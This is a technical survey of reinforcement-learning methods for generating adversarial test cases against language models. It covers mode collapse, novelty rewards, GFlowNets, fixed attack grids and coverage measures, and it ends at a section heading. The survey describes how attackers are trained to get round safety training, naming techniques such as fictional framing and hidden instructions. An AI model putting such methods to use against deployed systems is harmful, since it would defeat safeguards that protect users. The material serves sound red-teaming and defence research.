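# Goal-conditioned and hierarchical reinforcement learning for generating adversarial test cases

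## Adversarial testing by reinforcement learning, and the case for separate goals

Adversarial testing is the search for inputs or situations in which a system fails, so that its developers learn of the failures before its users do. The system may be a language model, a software agent that handles email and payments, or the program that steers a simulated car. For language models, the practice is usually called red teaming. At first, people did most of it by hand, writing prompts and reading the answers. Since about 2022, researchers have also trained a second model to write the test cases, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward.

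Models trained this way become good at breaking a system, but they tend to settle on one successful attack and repeat it with small changes, which researchers call mode collapse. One proposed remedy is to split the task between a goal proposer, which specifies a particular failure, and an attacker, which learns to cause whichever failure it is given. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning offers methods for training such an attacker. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides the task in a related way, with a higher level of the policy picking a subgoal or strategy and a lower level carrying it out. Both approaches are older than language-model red teaming, and much of the evidence about them comes from mazes, robots and video games.

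### The testing loop

The attacker produces an adversarial test case, which is an input or scenario built to make the system under test (the target) fail. A judge, which may be a classifier, a fixed rule or another model, then decides whether the target's response counts as a failure. That verdict becomes the attacker's reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the attacker to make rewarded test cases more likely.

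Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, ran a loop of this kind with open models. In each pass the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests, and a smaller model answered all 1,536. A classifier marked each answer, giving a reward of 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The learning rule, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then took each attack's reward, subtracted the average for the 16 attacks on the same request, and divided by the standard deviation of those 16 rewards. Attacks with rewards above the average for their request became more likely. If all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, every difference was zero and those attacks contributed nothing to the reward signal.

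The standard vocabulary, as Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, set it out, has few parts. At each step the learner observes a state s and picks an action a; the environment returns a reward r and a new state. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. The value V(s) of a state is the total reward the policy can expect from there on, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

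V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

For an attacker that writes text, the state is the conversation so far and an action is the next token or message. When an attack consists of one message, treating the whole message as a single action is often simplest.

### Why maximising reward produces repetition

Let x be a complete attack, R(x) its chance of success, and π(x) the probability that the attacker produces it. The expected reward is

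J(π) = Σ π(x)R(x).

This is a weighted average of the success chances, so it reaches its maximum, the best attack's success chance, only when all the weight is on that attack. If one attack works 90% of the time and a quite different one works 80% of the time, every attempt at the second lowers the average, and the formula has no term that rewards finding a separate attack. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, describe the outcome in red teaming as an attacker that generates a single high-reward sample with high probability, and OpenAI researchers have measured this collapse in a plain attacker.

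Ties look like an escape. If two attacks work equally well, any mixture of them is optimal, and an attacker could keep both. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that the learning process itself tends to break the tie. They followed idealised gradient ascent on the expected reward and derived how the odds between two outcomes i and j change over training time:

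d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here p is the current probability of an outcome and a is its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the current average. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's probability, so of two equally good attacks, the one the attacker already produces slightly more often gets the larger update and becomes more frequent still. This drift occurs only while the attacker still produces some worse attacks, because every advantage is zero when all outcomes earn the same reward. At the start of training, the attacker has plenty of worse attacks.

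The usual safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, give the standard form of the attacker's objective, which subtracts β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reward. The divergence is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the attacker's own outputs, where π₀ is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Its main job is to keep test cases close to natural language. Its effect on variety follows from a short calculation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) lays out. Maximise

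Σ π(x)R(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x)/π₀(x))

subject to the probabilities summing to 1. With a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint, setting the derivative for each π(x) to zero gives

R(x) − β[log(π(x)/π₀(x)) + 1] + λ = 0,

and rearranging gives the optimal policy:

π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp(R(x)/β).

So the best policy under the penalty is the starting model reweighted towards higher reward, and a smaller β makes the reweighting stronger. If the starting model produces two attacks equally often, with success chances of 0.9 and 0.5, the optimal policy with β = 1 produces the better attack about 1.5 times as often as the other. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 55, and with β = 0.01 it exceeds 10¹⁷.

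*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) correctly concludes from the same formula that total collapse cannot happen at the optimum, because every action that had some probability at the start keeps some. But a probability of one in 10¹⁷ is of no use to a tester, even one with a hundred million attempts.

The penalty also does not correct a starting model that strongly favors some attacks over others. A theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) states that equally rewarded answers keep exactly the proportions they had at the start. If the starting model writes one style of attack 99 times as often as another that works just as well, the ratio stays at 99 to 1 during training.

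In practice, training against a pass/fail judge narrows the range of successful outputs. This theorem implies that it should not, because all outputs certain to pass earn the same reward and so should keep their starting proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation. A real network usually cannot represent the ideal tilted distribution, but it can represent a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one valid output. When β is small, the gain in successes outweighs the lost resemblance to the starting model, so training moves toward the concentrated policy. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

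A larger β can hurt performance. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried penalties of several strengths on a small language model. On a planning task where the starting model was already varied, β = 0.3 preserved the variety, and the model solved 83% of problems within eight tries. On a mathematics task, the model solved only 21% with the same setting, compared with 82% for an alternative that replayed earlier solutions. Hong and colleagues found the same trade-off with attackers, because a policy held close to a starting model that is bad at red teaming stays bad at it. Choosing tokens more randomly is not a substitute for the penalty. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried it in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), the variety of strategies did not return.

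### Ten kinds of failure and a hundred attempts

Suppose a target has ten distinct kinds of failure, and a tester has 100 attempts to cause them. Each attempt aims at one kind and can produce only that kind. An attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 for the easiest kind, 0.5 for each of four middling kinds, and 0.1 for each of five hard kinds.

Suppose an attacker has 100 attempts to find ten kinds of failure. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.9 for the one easy kind, 0.5 for each of four middling kinds, and 0.1 for each of five hard kinds. An attacker that maximises expected reward uses every attempt on the easy kind and gets about 90 successes, all of the same kind. If it instead makes ten attempts at each kind, the expected number of successes is 9 + 4 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 34. The chance of finding a kind with success probability p at least once in ten attempts is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is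 almost 1 for the easy and middling kinds and about 0.65 for each hard one, so the attacker finds about eight kinds on average.

| Plan | Attempts | Expected successes | Expected kinds found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the easiest kind | 100 | 90 | 1 |
| Ten attempts at each kind | 100 | 34 | 8.3 |
| Stay with each kind until its first success | about 59 on average | 10 | 10 |
| Even spread over a list that lacks two hard kinds | 100 | 40 | 7.2 |

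Attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as failures of the target, falls from 90% in the first row to 34% in the second. Coverage, the share of the target's distinct ways of failing that the test cases reveal, rises from 10% to about 83%. With the first attacker's 10% coverage, a developer who fixes every problem it found has fixed only one in ten.

The last row shows the weakness of the remedy. If the list of goals omits two of the hard kinds of failure, the attacker can never find more than eight kinds, however many attempts it makes. The tester's measurements would improve anyway. The success rate rises to 40% because the list has fewer hard goals, and the attacker reaches 90% of the listed goals, compared with 83% for the complete list. A more skilled attacker cannot make up for goals that the goal proposer missed, though in a real system an attack aimed at one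 failure may cause another by chance.

### Goals, options and curricula

One way to act on a list of goals is to train a separate attacker for each. It takes less compute to train a goal-conditioned policy, which is a single policy that receives the goal as an extra input. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces this idea to work by Kaelbling in 1993. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives the usual formal set-up, in which each goal g has its own reward function. An episode begins by drawing a starting state and a goal. The goal stays fixed until the episode ends, and the policy picks each action based on the current state and the goal.

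In goal-conditioned adversarial testing, the judge must check whether the target failed in the way the goal describes. If any failure earned the reward, the policy could go back to the easiest attack regardless of its goal.

The value function can also take the goal as an input. In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) trained one function V(s,g) to estimate the reward that a learner in state s can expect when it pursues goal g. If the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no discount, V(s,g) is the probability of reaching the goal. An attacker could use such a function halfway through a conversation to estimate how likely it still is to cause a given failure.

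The attraction is that what is learned for one goal can help with others. Schaul and colleagues treated known values as a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, compressed each row and column into a short list of numbers, and trained networks to produce those lists from the states and goals themselves. In a maze of four rooms, a function trained on goals in three of the rooms was good enough to guide a learner to goals in the fourth. The transfer relied on goals and states having the same description, and on training data that already included states from the fourth room, support that a goal unlike anything in training would not have. Schaul and colleagues also set aside what they called "the thorny issue of where goals come from" and used maze states as goals.

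Options are the classic building block of hierarchical methods. Sutton and colleagues defined an option as a triple ⟨I, π, τ⟩, where I is the set of states in which it may start, π is the policy it follows, and τ(s) is the probability that it stops in state s. In their example of opening a door, the option can start wherever there is a door, its policy reaches for, grasps and turns the knob, and it stops when the door is open. A higher-level policy chooses among options much as an ordinary policy chooses among actions, and an ordinary action is an option that lasts one step. The stopping rule may also depend on what has happened since the option began, which allows a time limit. In a multi-turn attack, an option might be a line of persuasion that can begin once the target has replied, continues for several messages, and ends when the target complies or has refused three times.

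Schaul and colleagues point out that a value function for a single goal already yields an option, in which the agent takes whichever action leads to the highest value and stops at the goal. But an option can also be a pattern of behaviour that serves many goals without having one of its own.

An automatic curriculum chooses which goals to practise next based on the learner's current performance. The third row of the table uses a very simple rule of this type, which drops a goal after its first success and so moves effort from the easy kinds to the hard ones. Under that rule, it takes about 59 attempts on average to succeed at all ten kinds. Choosing goals during training is harder because the success chances change as the attacker learns, so a goal that is out of reach now may be worth practising later.

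### What to seek and how to bring it about

In this literature, "hierarchy" and "diversity" can refer to the choice of which failure to seek, such as leaked credentials or an unauthorised payment. They can also refer to the choice of technique for causing it, such as a false claim of authority or an instruction hidden in a document. A goal proposer normally makes the first choice, and a high-level policy that selects strategies makes the second. *ASPIRE* (2026), a system for testing software agents, scores the diversity of consequences among its successes separately from the diversity of methods.

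The difference between what an attacker seeks and how it seeks it matters because variety in one does not bring variety in the other. Tava's experiment tests this almost directly, since a list of harmful requests fixed what to seek and the attacker was free to choose how. Tava measured variety as the average distance between the embeddings of attacks written for the same request. Embeddings are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning near one another. Over 24 rounds of attacker training, that distance fell to 61–63% of its starting level in three runs, while the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the original target rose from almost nothing to 58–85%. One family of techniques, which presents a request as fiction or as a hypothetical, grew from 14% of successes early in training to 63% late in it. The fixed list kept the attacker working on every request,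 but the attacker came to handle most of them in much the same way.

In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) retrained the target to refuse attacks that had worked, and tested whether this caused the narrowing by leaving the target unchanged in one run. The attacks narrowed sooner in that run. After 12 rounds the distance was 0.50 of its starting level, compared with 0.89 in the run with a retrained target. After 24 rounds the two runs were at 0.52 and 0.55. Each condition had a single run, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the attacks plainly narrowed without retraining the target. The reward formula predicts this narrowing for each request. A goal list stops the attacker from dropping the hard goals, but the pressure towards one best method remains within each goal.

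### Measuring coverage

Measuring true coverage requires a complete list of the ways a target can fail, which nobody has for a real system. Researchers use substitute measures, and these can give conflicting results for the same set of attacks.

Mean embedding distance, which Tava used, averages the distance over all pairs of test cases. It needs no list of categories, but it is a poor guide to how many groups the test cases form. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compares arrangements of 16 points in a unit square. Four points piled on each corner gave an average distance of 0.91, the highest possible, while a clearly more varied arrangement scored 0.71. An attacker with four very different tricks could therefore score higher than one with sixteen. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, tested 21 embedding measures on collections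 whose variety they controlled. They found that several did better than mean distance, the most common choice, and they advise against using it. Attack length also affects the score. In Tava's untrained attacker, longer attacks were already closer together than short ones, and training made attacks longer. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final figures for the three runs rose to between 0.68 and 0.72, so the loss was smaller but did not disappear.

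Measures of wording have the opposite fault, because an attacker can satisfy them by rephrasing. SelfBLEU, which Hong and colleagues used alongside embedding distance, scores how many short word sequences a test case shares with the others. *PIPETTE* (2026) reports that red-teaming attackers do satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. In Tava's second study, a similar measure of shared three-word sequences hardly changed while the embedding distance fell by about half.

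A more direct approach is to sort successful attacks into categories and count the categories reached. *AutoPI* (2026), a system that tests agents against malicious instructions in the material they read, defines coverage as the fraction of techniques in a taxonomy that produce at least one success. It labels each success afterwards from its text, so an attacker gets no credit for a technique it meant to use but did not. The count grows with the number of successes, so *AutoPI* compares attackers at equal sample sizes. Coverage also gives a technique the same credit for one lucky success as for a hundred successes.

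Entropy takes the proportions into account. If a share pᵢ of the successes uses technique i, then

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and 2 to the power H gives an effective count. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) explains the effective count as the number of equally common types that would be just as diverse. Ten techniques with ten successes each give an effective count of 10. If one technique accounts for 91 successes and nine others for one each, the simple count is still ten, but H is about 0.72 and the effective count is about 1.6. *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) places both numbers in one family, in which a parameter sets how much rare types matter, and warns against attaching too much importance to any single number.

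*ASPIRE* divides H by its largest possible value, so a perfectly even spread scores 1. The score then depends on which categories the calculation includes. An attacker that uses two techniques equally often scores 1 if the list contains only those two, and 0.30 if it contains ten.

Entropy also doesn't measure variation within a category. In one of Tava's runs, the mix of techniques became more even during training, but attacks on the same request using the same technique became more similar, with their average distance falling from 0.21 to 0.13. A count of techniques would have shown an improvement. A category measure is also limited by its taxonomy, much like the attacker with two goals missing from its list, because a new kind of failure is either assigned to the nearest existing category or not counted. *AutoPI* reports embedding diversity alongside its category count as a check that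 doesn't depend on a taxonomy.

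## Attackers without a learned goal proposer: novelty rewards, proportional sampling and fixed grids

A learned goal proposer adds a component that can fail in its own ways, so it is worth building only if it finds failures that simpler attackers miss. The main simpler methods reward the attacker for novelty, train it to sample attacks in proportion to their reward, or give it a fixed grid of attack types to fill.

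### Novelty rewards

Curiosity-driven red teaming, which Hong and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds bonuses to the KL-penalised reward. For an attack x and the target's answer y, the attacker maximises the average of

R(y) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)) − λ₀ log π(x) + λ₁B₁(x) + λ₂B₂(x).

The term −λ₀ log π(x) is an entropy bonus. It is larger for texts that the attacker was unlikely to write, so it encourages randomness. B₁ is the negative of x's SelfBLEU score against earlier test cases. B₂ does the same for meaning:

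B₂(x) = −Σ cos(φ(x), φ(x′)),

where φ(x) is the embedding of x and the sum runs over all earlier test cases x′. Both novelty bonuses depend on the attacker's history, so an attack earns less each time the attacker repeats it. The entropy bonus has no memory, and an attacker can keep earning it by choosing at random among the same few attacks.

Hong and colleagues used GPT-2 (137 million parameters) as the attacker and trained it with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In one task, the attacker added a few words to the opening of a film review, and a classifier scored the target's continuation for toxicity. The curiosity-driven attacker caused about as many toxic continuations as a plain one, with clearly more variety in wording and meaning. Against two instruction-following targets, it also caused more failures, perhaps because successful attacks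 were harder to find there and exploration helped. The entropy bonus alone raised embedding diversity slightly and left SelfBLEU unchanged, while the SelfBLEU bonus improved both. The bonuses reward these same two quantities, so the gains in variety show that the attacker learned to improve what it was rewarded for.

Their most striking result came from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Its developers had reported no toxic answers on a standard test, and the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the classifier marked as toxic. But four sample answers are polite and merely confused. One denies that college football is a real sport. The classifier rated these four between 51% and 94% likely to be toxic, so at least some of the 196 look like classifier errors. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024)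 tried the same method on the same model with a different safety classifier, Llama Guard. The attacks were varied, with a mean embedding distance of 0.85, but none succeeded.

The ten-failure example shows why the bonuses are hard to balance. An attempt at the easy kind earns 0.9 on average, and an attempt at a hard kind earns 0.1. Suppose novelty runs from 0 to 1 and has weight λ. Even when the easy attack has no novelty left and the hard one is entirely new, the hard one earns more only if λ exceeds 0.8. At that weight, a text that never succeeds earns more than the hard attack if its novelty is more than 0.125 higher, so the attacker can end up pursuing harmless novelties. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the right weights can depend on the model and the task.

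Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RedRFT*, rebuilt five attackers of this type on one PPO code base, so that they differed only in their novelty rewards and constraints, and gave each 50,000 queries. The five were plain PPO, an attacker rewarded for varied answers from the target, the curiosity-driven attacker, and two later variants, DiveR-CT and CALM. CALM, which rewards novelty at every token, did about as well as attackers that receive the bonus once per prompt. Collecting 256 attacks before each update was more stable than collecting 32 or 64. Low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, also helped. Zheng and colleagues call both low-rank adaptation and the KL penalty necessary, but they also report that the curiosity-driven attacker scored about the same without the penalty and fell well behind only when both were removed.

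They also report that constraints work better than fixed penalties. DiveR-CT sets a limit on gibberish and automatically adjusts the penalty to meet it. It beat the curiosity-driven attacker, whose penalty is fixed. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the constraint, because DiveR-CT also differs in measuring novelty only against an attack's nearest neighbours.

No algorithm scored above 0.5 on the benchmark's combined measure of toxicity and diversity. Zheng and colleagues built that measure because earlier researchers had reported the novelty bonuses recorded during training. Those bonuses compare each attack with the attacks made so far, so early and late attacks are judged against different sets. The new measure is calculated after training and scores each attack by its distance from its neighbours in the complete set. When Zheng and colleagues used this score as a reward, the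 resulting attacker clearly beat the others on film reviews and tied on instructions. The win is hard to interpret because the attacker had trained on part of the score used to rank it. All the experiments used models of GPT-2's size, so they are weak evidence of how the five algorithms would rank against a current model.

### Sampling in proportion to reward

A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward. If one attack has twice the reward of another, the ideal attacker writes it twice as often and keeps writing the other. Lee and colleagues brought the method to red teaming. They defined the reward of an attack x as

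R(x) = exp((1/β) · E[log c(x,y)]) · π₀(x)^(1/γ).

Here c(x,y) is the judge's probability that the answer y is harmful, and the average runs over several answers from the target. The second factor keeps attacks close to natural language, and β and γ control how sharply each factor separates good attacks from bad ones.

The attacker should then write x with probability R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of R over every possible text. Nobody can compute that sum, so the training procedure treats log Z as one more number to learn. For each attack it computes the loss

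(log Z + log π(x) − log R(x))²

and adjusts both the attacker and log Z to reduce it. The loss is zero for every text only when π(x) = R(x)/Z. The formula works for any text, including one that an earlier version of the attacker wrote, so Lee and colleagues drew about half of the training attacks from a store of old ones. Plain PPO learns only from fresh attempts and can forget an attack that it has stopped producing.

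With γ = 1, the ideal distribution has almost the same form as the KL-penalised optimum in the previous section. Lee and colleagues note that for text, GFlowNets are equivalent to a known kind of reinforcement learning that maximises reward and entropy together. Their advantage is therefore in how they reach the distribution, which can still be very narrow. For the earlier pair of attacks, now with constant judge scores of 0.9 and 0.5, the ideal attacker writes the better one 1.8 times as often as the other with β = 1 and more than 10²⁵ times as often with β = 0.01, an even stronger preference than under the KL penalty.

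Lee and colleagues tried values of β across that range and found that the GFlowNet lost either much of its diversity or much of its success. Against a Gemma model with safety training, only 12% of its attacks worked. They then added a second stage, in which they collected every first-stage attack that passed thresholds for harm and fluency, went back to the starting model, and trained it to imitate these attacks, weighting each equally. This took under 5% of the training time and raised the success rate to 85%. The collection matters more than the first attacker's final state, because it includes good attacks that the attacker later stopped generating.

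REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning method with no diversity term, succeeded 98% of the time against the same Gemma model, but its prompts were nearly identical to one another. When Lee and colleagues tried those prompts on ten other models, they worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine. The two-stage attacker succeeded on all ten, at rates from 23% to 77%.

Kwon and colleagues attribute the remaining instability to errors in estimating Z and to noisy rewards. When the estimate of log Z is too low, the loss pushes up the probability of every attack in a batch, good or bad, and when it is too high, the loss pushes them all down. These effects cancel on average over the attacker's own samples but not within a single batch, which makes the updates erratic. The rewards are noisy because the judge gives some gibberish scores of 0.2 or 0.3, and the attacker learns to produce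 more of it.

Stable-GFlowNet removes Z by comparing attacks in pairs. Its loss for attacks x₁ and x₂ is

[log(π(x₁)/π(x₂)) − log(R(x₁)/R(x₂))]².

Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and denominator of each ratio. The ideal attacker is still the same. To show this, let f(x) = log π(x) − log R(x). The loss is then the squared difference between f(x₁) and f(x₂), and its average over independent pairs is twice the variance of f. The variance is zero only when f is constant, so π(x) must be proportional to R(x). The method also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since noise could explain the difference.

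Kwon and colleagues also changed the fluency term. They set the reward to zero if the few least likely words in an attack are too improbable, rather than multiplying the reward by the attack's probability under the starting model. Attacks that pass this check keep their full reward, so the ideal attacker writes equally good ones equally often, regardless of their probability under the starting model.

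To count distinct attacks, Kwon and colleagues generated 1,024 attacks with each method and grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity. The averages over three runs were:

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct groups |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 92% | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity | 37% | 4 |
| GFlowNet | 94% | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 93% | 134 |

Adding the curiosity reward cut the success rate by more than half here. It also added one group, but that gain is within the variation between runs. More of Stable-GFlowNet's improvement came from the new fluency term than from removing Z. In a separate series of tests, the ordinary GFlowNet loss found 14 groups with the old fluency term and 67 with the new one. Switching to the pairwise loss, which removes Z, raised that to 108, and ignoring near-ties raised it to 121.

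### Retraining the target

Repairing the failures an attacker has already found also removes the reward for repeating them. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) ran a GFlowNet attacker for a fixed number of steps, collected the successful attacks and fine-tuned the target to refuse them. They then reset the attacker to its starting weights, emptied its store of old attacks and began again. They trained a final attacker on the attacks from all rounds. Easy failures stop yielding reward after the first round, so later attackers have to find harder ones, which creates a curriculum without anyone listing goals. Diversity levelled off after about five rounds.

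Yun and colleagues compared methods by fine-tuning a target on one method's attacks and then attacking it with another's. Attacks from the new method succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on ordinary GFlowNet attacks, while GFlowNet attacks succeeded 0.07% of the time against a target trained on the new method's attacks. The conference abstract of *Active Attacks* presents these figures as an improvement from 0.07% to 31.28%, a gain of more than 400 times. But the two rates belong to different attackers facing different targets, and 0.07% is so close to zero that a few more successes would change the ratio greatly. The two rates are a strong result even without the ratio. The retraining added 78 minutes to a run of about 22 and a half hours.

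After training on these attacks, four targets resisted an average of 99.7% of attacks from a range of methods, compared with 91.0% after training on GFlowNet attacks and 82.9% after training on attacks from a PPO attacker rewarded for novelty.

In Tava's experiment, retraining the target slowed the narrowing of attacks but did not prevent it. Active Attacks can tolerate some narrowing because each round may settle on a few attacks, provided that they differ from those of previous rounds. Later rounds attack a changed target, however, so a tester who wants to know about the original system needs to retry any late success on it. If refusal training generalizes beyond the collected attacks, it may also remove some of the original system's failures before any attacker has found them.

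### Fixed grids

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) specified the variety they wanted in advance. They made a grid with ten risk categories, such as criminal planning or self-harm, along one side and ten attack styles, such as role play or misspellings, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds the best attack found so far for that combination. The method comes from MAP-Elites, an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best solution of each type.

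At each step, the program picks a random attack from the grid and a destination cell, favoring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the destination cell's category and then its style. If the result is too similar to the original attack, the program discards it. Otherwise the target answers it, and a judge compares that answer with the one the cell's current attack produced. The cell keeps the attack that produced the more harmful answer. The method does not train the attacker and improves only by updating the attacks in the grid.

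After 2,000 steps, about 92% of the attacks in the grid worked against two Llama chat models. The exchange between cells was important, since success rates were lower when Samvelyan and colleagues wrote each attack from scratch or improved each cell using only its own contents. An attack that works for one risk can often be adapted to another with a small change.

The same ease of transfer makes the grid a weaker measure of variety. Without the similarity check, the success rate rose to 99%, but near-copies of a few strong attacks spread across many cells, and the SelfBLEU score rose from 0.42 to 0.79. A full grid can therefore hold few distinct attacks. The program also files each attack under the requested cell without checking that the rewritten text has the requested style. Samvelyan and colleagues did this deliberately because classifiers make mistakes, but it means that the labels record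 only which style was requested.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, kept the grid and trained the attackers. Their version has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. At each training step, an attacker receives a category c and a style s in its prompt and writes an attack x. Its reward is the average over the target's answers y of

p(c | x,y) · p(s | x) · r(x,y),

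where r is the judge's probability that the answer is unsafe, and the other factors are the probabilities that the answer falls in the requested category and the attack has the requested style. Multiplying them makes off-goal successes nearly worthless. An attack that almost always succeeds (0.95) in the right style (0.9) but rarely in the right category (0.05) earns 0.04. A weaker attack that succeeds with probability 0.6 and scores 0.9 on both labels earns 0.49.

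This is a goal-conditioned policy, and its goal proposer is a hand-made table with a random draw. Wang and colleagues divided the styles among four small attackers, reassigned them every 400 steps according to which styles each attacker produced most, and kept a separate store of good attacks for every cell. The learning rule was the GFlowNet's. They gave all the trained attackers the same number of evaluations and measured the share of the 154 cells that each method filled:

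| Attacker | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 40% | 66% | 46% |
| Imitation of example attacks, no cell given | 60% | 69% | 73% |
| Imitation of example attacks, cell given | 75% | 83% | 82% |
| REINFORCE | 58% | 58% | 68% |
| GFlowNet | 74% | 75% | 80% |
| Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming | 96% | 98% | 98% |

The two imitation rows differ only in whether the attacker learns to write for a named cell, so comparing them is the cleanest test of goal conditioning. Naming the cell raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points, which brought an attacker trained without reinforcement learning up to the GFlowNet's level or above it. REINFORCE started from the imitation model without cells and ended with lower coverage than that model on all three targets.

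The bottom row combines several changes. In tests on smaller targets, Wang and colleagues found that training several attackers was enough to beat the single GFlowNet. Adding separate stores for each cell improved results further, and conditioning on the cell improved them again.

Wang and colleagues count a cell as filled once it contains any attack, however weak, so the percentages in this table overstate how many cells revealed a failure. They also report the sum of the best harm scores over all cells. On the Llama model, this was 102 out of a possible 154 for the conditioned method and 80 for the GFlowNet. Dividing by the number of filled cells gives an average of about 0.7 for both. The averages are also close on the other two targets, and each method is ahead on one. Conditioning filled more cells, but with attacks of about the same strength.

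The comparison favours the conditioned attackers in one respect, since they trained on the categories that the test counted and the GFlowNet did not. Wang and colleagues checked part of this by having a different model relabel the styles. The summed score for the Llama model fell from 102 to 96, and the GFlowNet's fell from 80 to 72, so the lead doesn't depend on how one model labels role play or slang. It may still depend on the list of styles, and Wang and colleagues leave testing other taxonomies to future work.

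### Novelty over what?

Whether novelty alone gives coverage depends on what is measured for novelty. Hong and colleagues measured the wording and embeddings of prompts. By that measure, an attacker rewarded for drawing varied answers from the target did worse than the curiosity-driven one. But a tester looking for distinct failures cares at least as much about the answers, because a hundred very different prompts that all draw out the same insult reveal only one failure.

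Yun and colleagues found this gap in practice. The novelty-rewarded PPO attacker and the GFlowNet both had fairly high embedding distances, but their attacks were concentrated in a few of Llama Guard's harm categories. Yun and colleagues therefore added a categorical distance, which is 0 for two attacks in the same category and 1 otherwise. Its average is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories. The older attackers did poorly on this measure, and Active Attacks did better without being given categories as goals. An attacker can therefore spread across categories without a goal list, but Active Attacks did so because the target changed, not because its reward included novelty.

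The choice of measure can even reverse a ranking. Kwon and colleagues counted 33 groups of successful attacks for Rainbow Teaming and 18 for the GFlowNet, but on Wang and colleagues' grid, the GFlowNet filled more cells than Rainbow Teaming on every target. The models and settings also differed, so the measure may not explain the whole reversal. Rainbow Teaming's poor result is odd because most of the grid's styles come from Rainbow Teaming's own list. One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues labelled attacks by what they contained, whereas Rainbow Teaming labels them by what its generator was prompted to produce.

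Retraining the target makes it possible to compare attack methods without a list of categories. If method B's attacks still succeed against a target trained on method A's, then B has found something that A missed. Kwon and colleagues ran this test on several methods. Stable-GFlowNet succeeded 83% of the time against a target trained on Rainbow Teaming's attacks, while Rainbow Teaming succeeded 0.2% of the time against a target trained on Stable-GFlowNet's. Stable-GFlowNet also beat the ordinary GFlowNet, by 23% to 0.03%. An attacker without goals can therefore find many attacks that a fixed grid misses, at least when the grid relies on an untrained model to write the attacks. Neither Kwon and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested the other group's method, so these experiments don't compare the strongest attacker without goals to the strongest one with a fixed grid.

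A grid also reveals little about which failures remain undiscovered inside each cell. Samvelyan and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on 1,200 of their attacks, and the success rate of held-out attacks fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new run of Rainbow Teaming against the fine-tuned model, with the same categories and styles, still reached 39%, because the cells contained failures that the earlier runs had not found. More cells would help, and so would a reward for novelty within a cell. GPT-Red, a system for finding prompt injections, rewards novelty at the level of techniques, but someone still has to decide when two techniques are different.

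For most of these attackers, the developers of Llama Guard at Meta made that kind of decision. Its categories form one axis of Wang and colleagues' grid, supply Yun and colleagues' measure of distance, and were the starting point for Rainbow Teaming's list of risks. Llama Guard also served as the judge in much of the training, so it determined what counted as a failure as well as how failures differed. These attackers would normally get no reward for making an agent pay the wrong supplier or a model fabricate a test result. More novel prompts would not change that, because an attacker can only learn to cause failures that its judge detects.

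## OpenAI's two-step red teamer

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained one attacker on thousands of goals, each with its own test of success. Goal-specific tests can detect failures that no single classifier covers. The paper is the most direct experiment in red teaming on choosing which failure to cause separately from causing it. The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacker was a model without safety training, about the size of GPT-3.5, so the success rates below describe 2024 models.

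### The plain attacker

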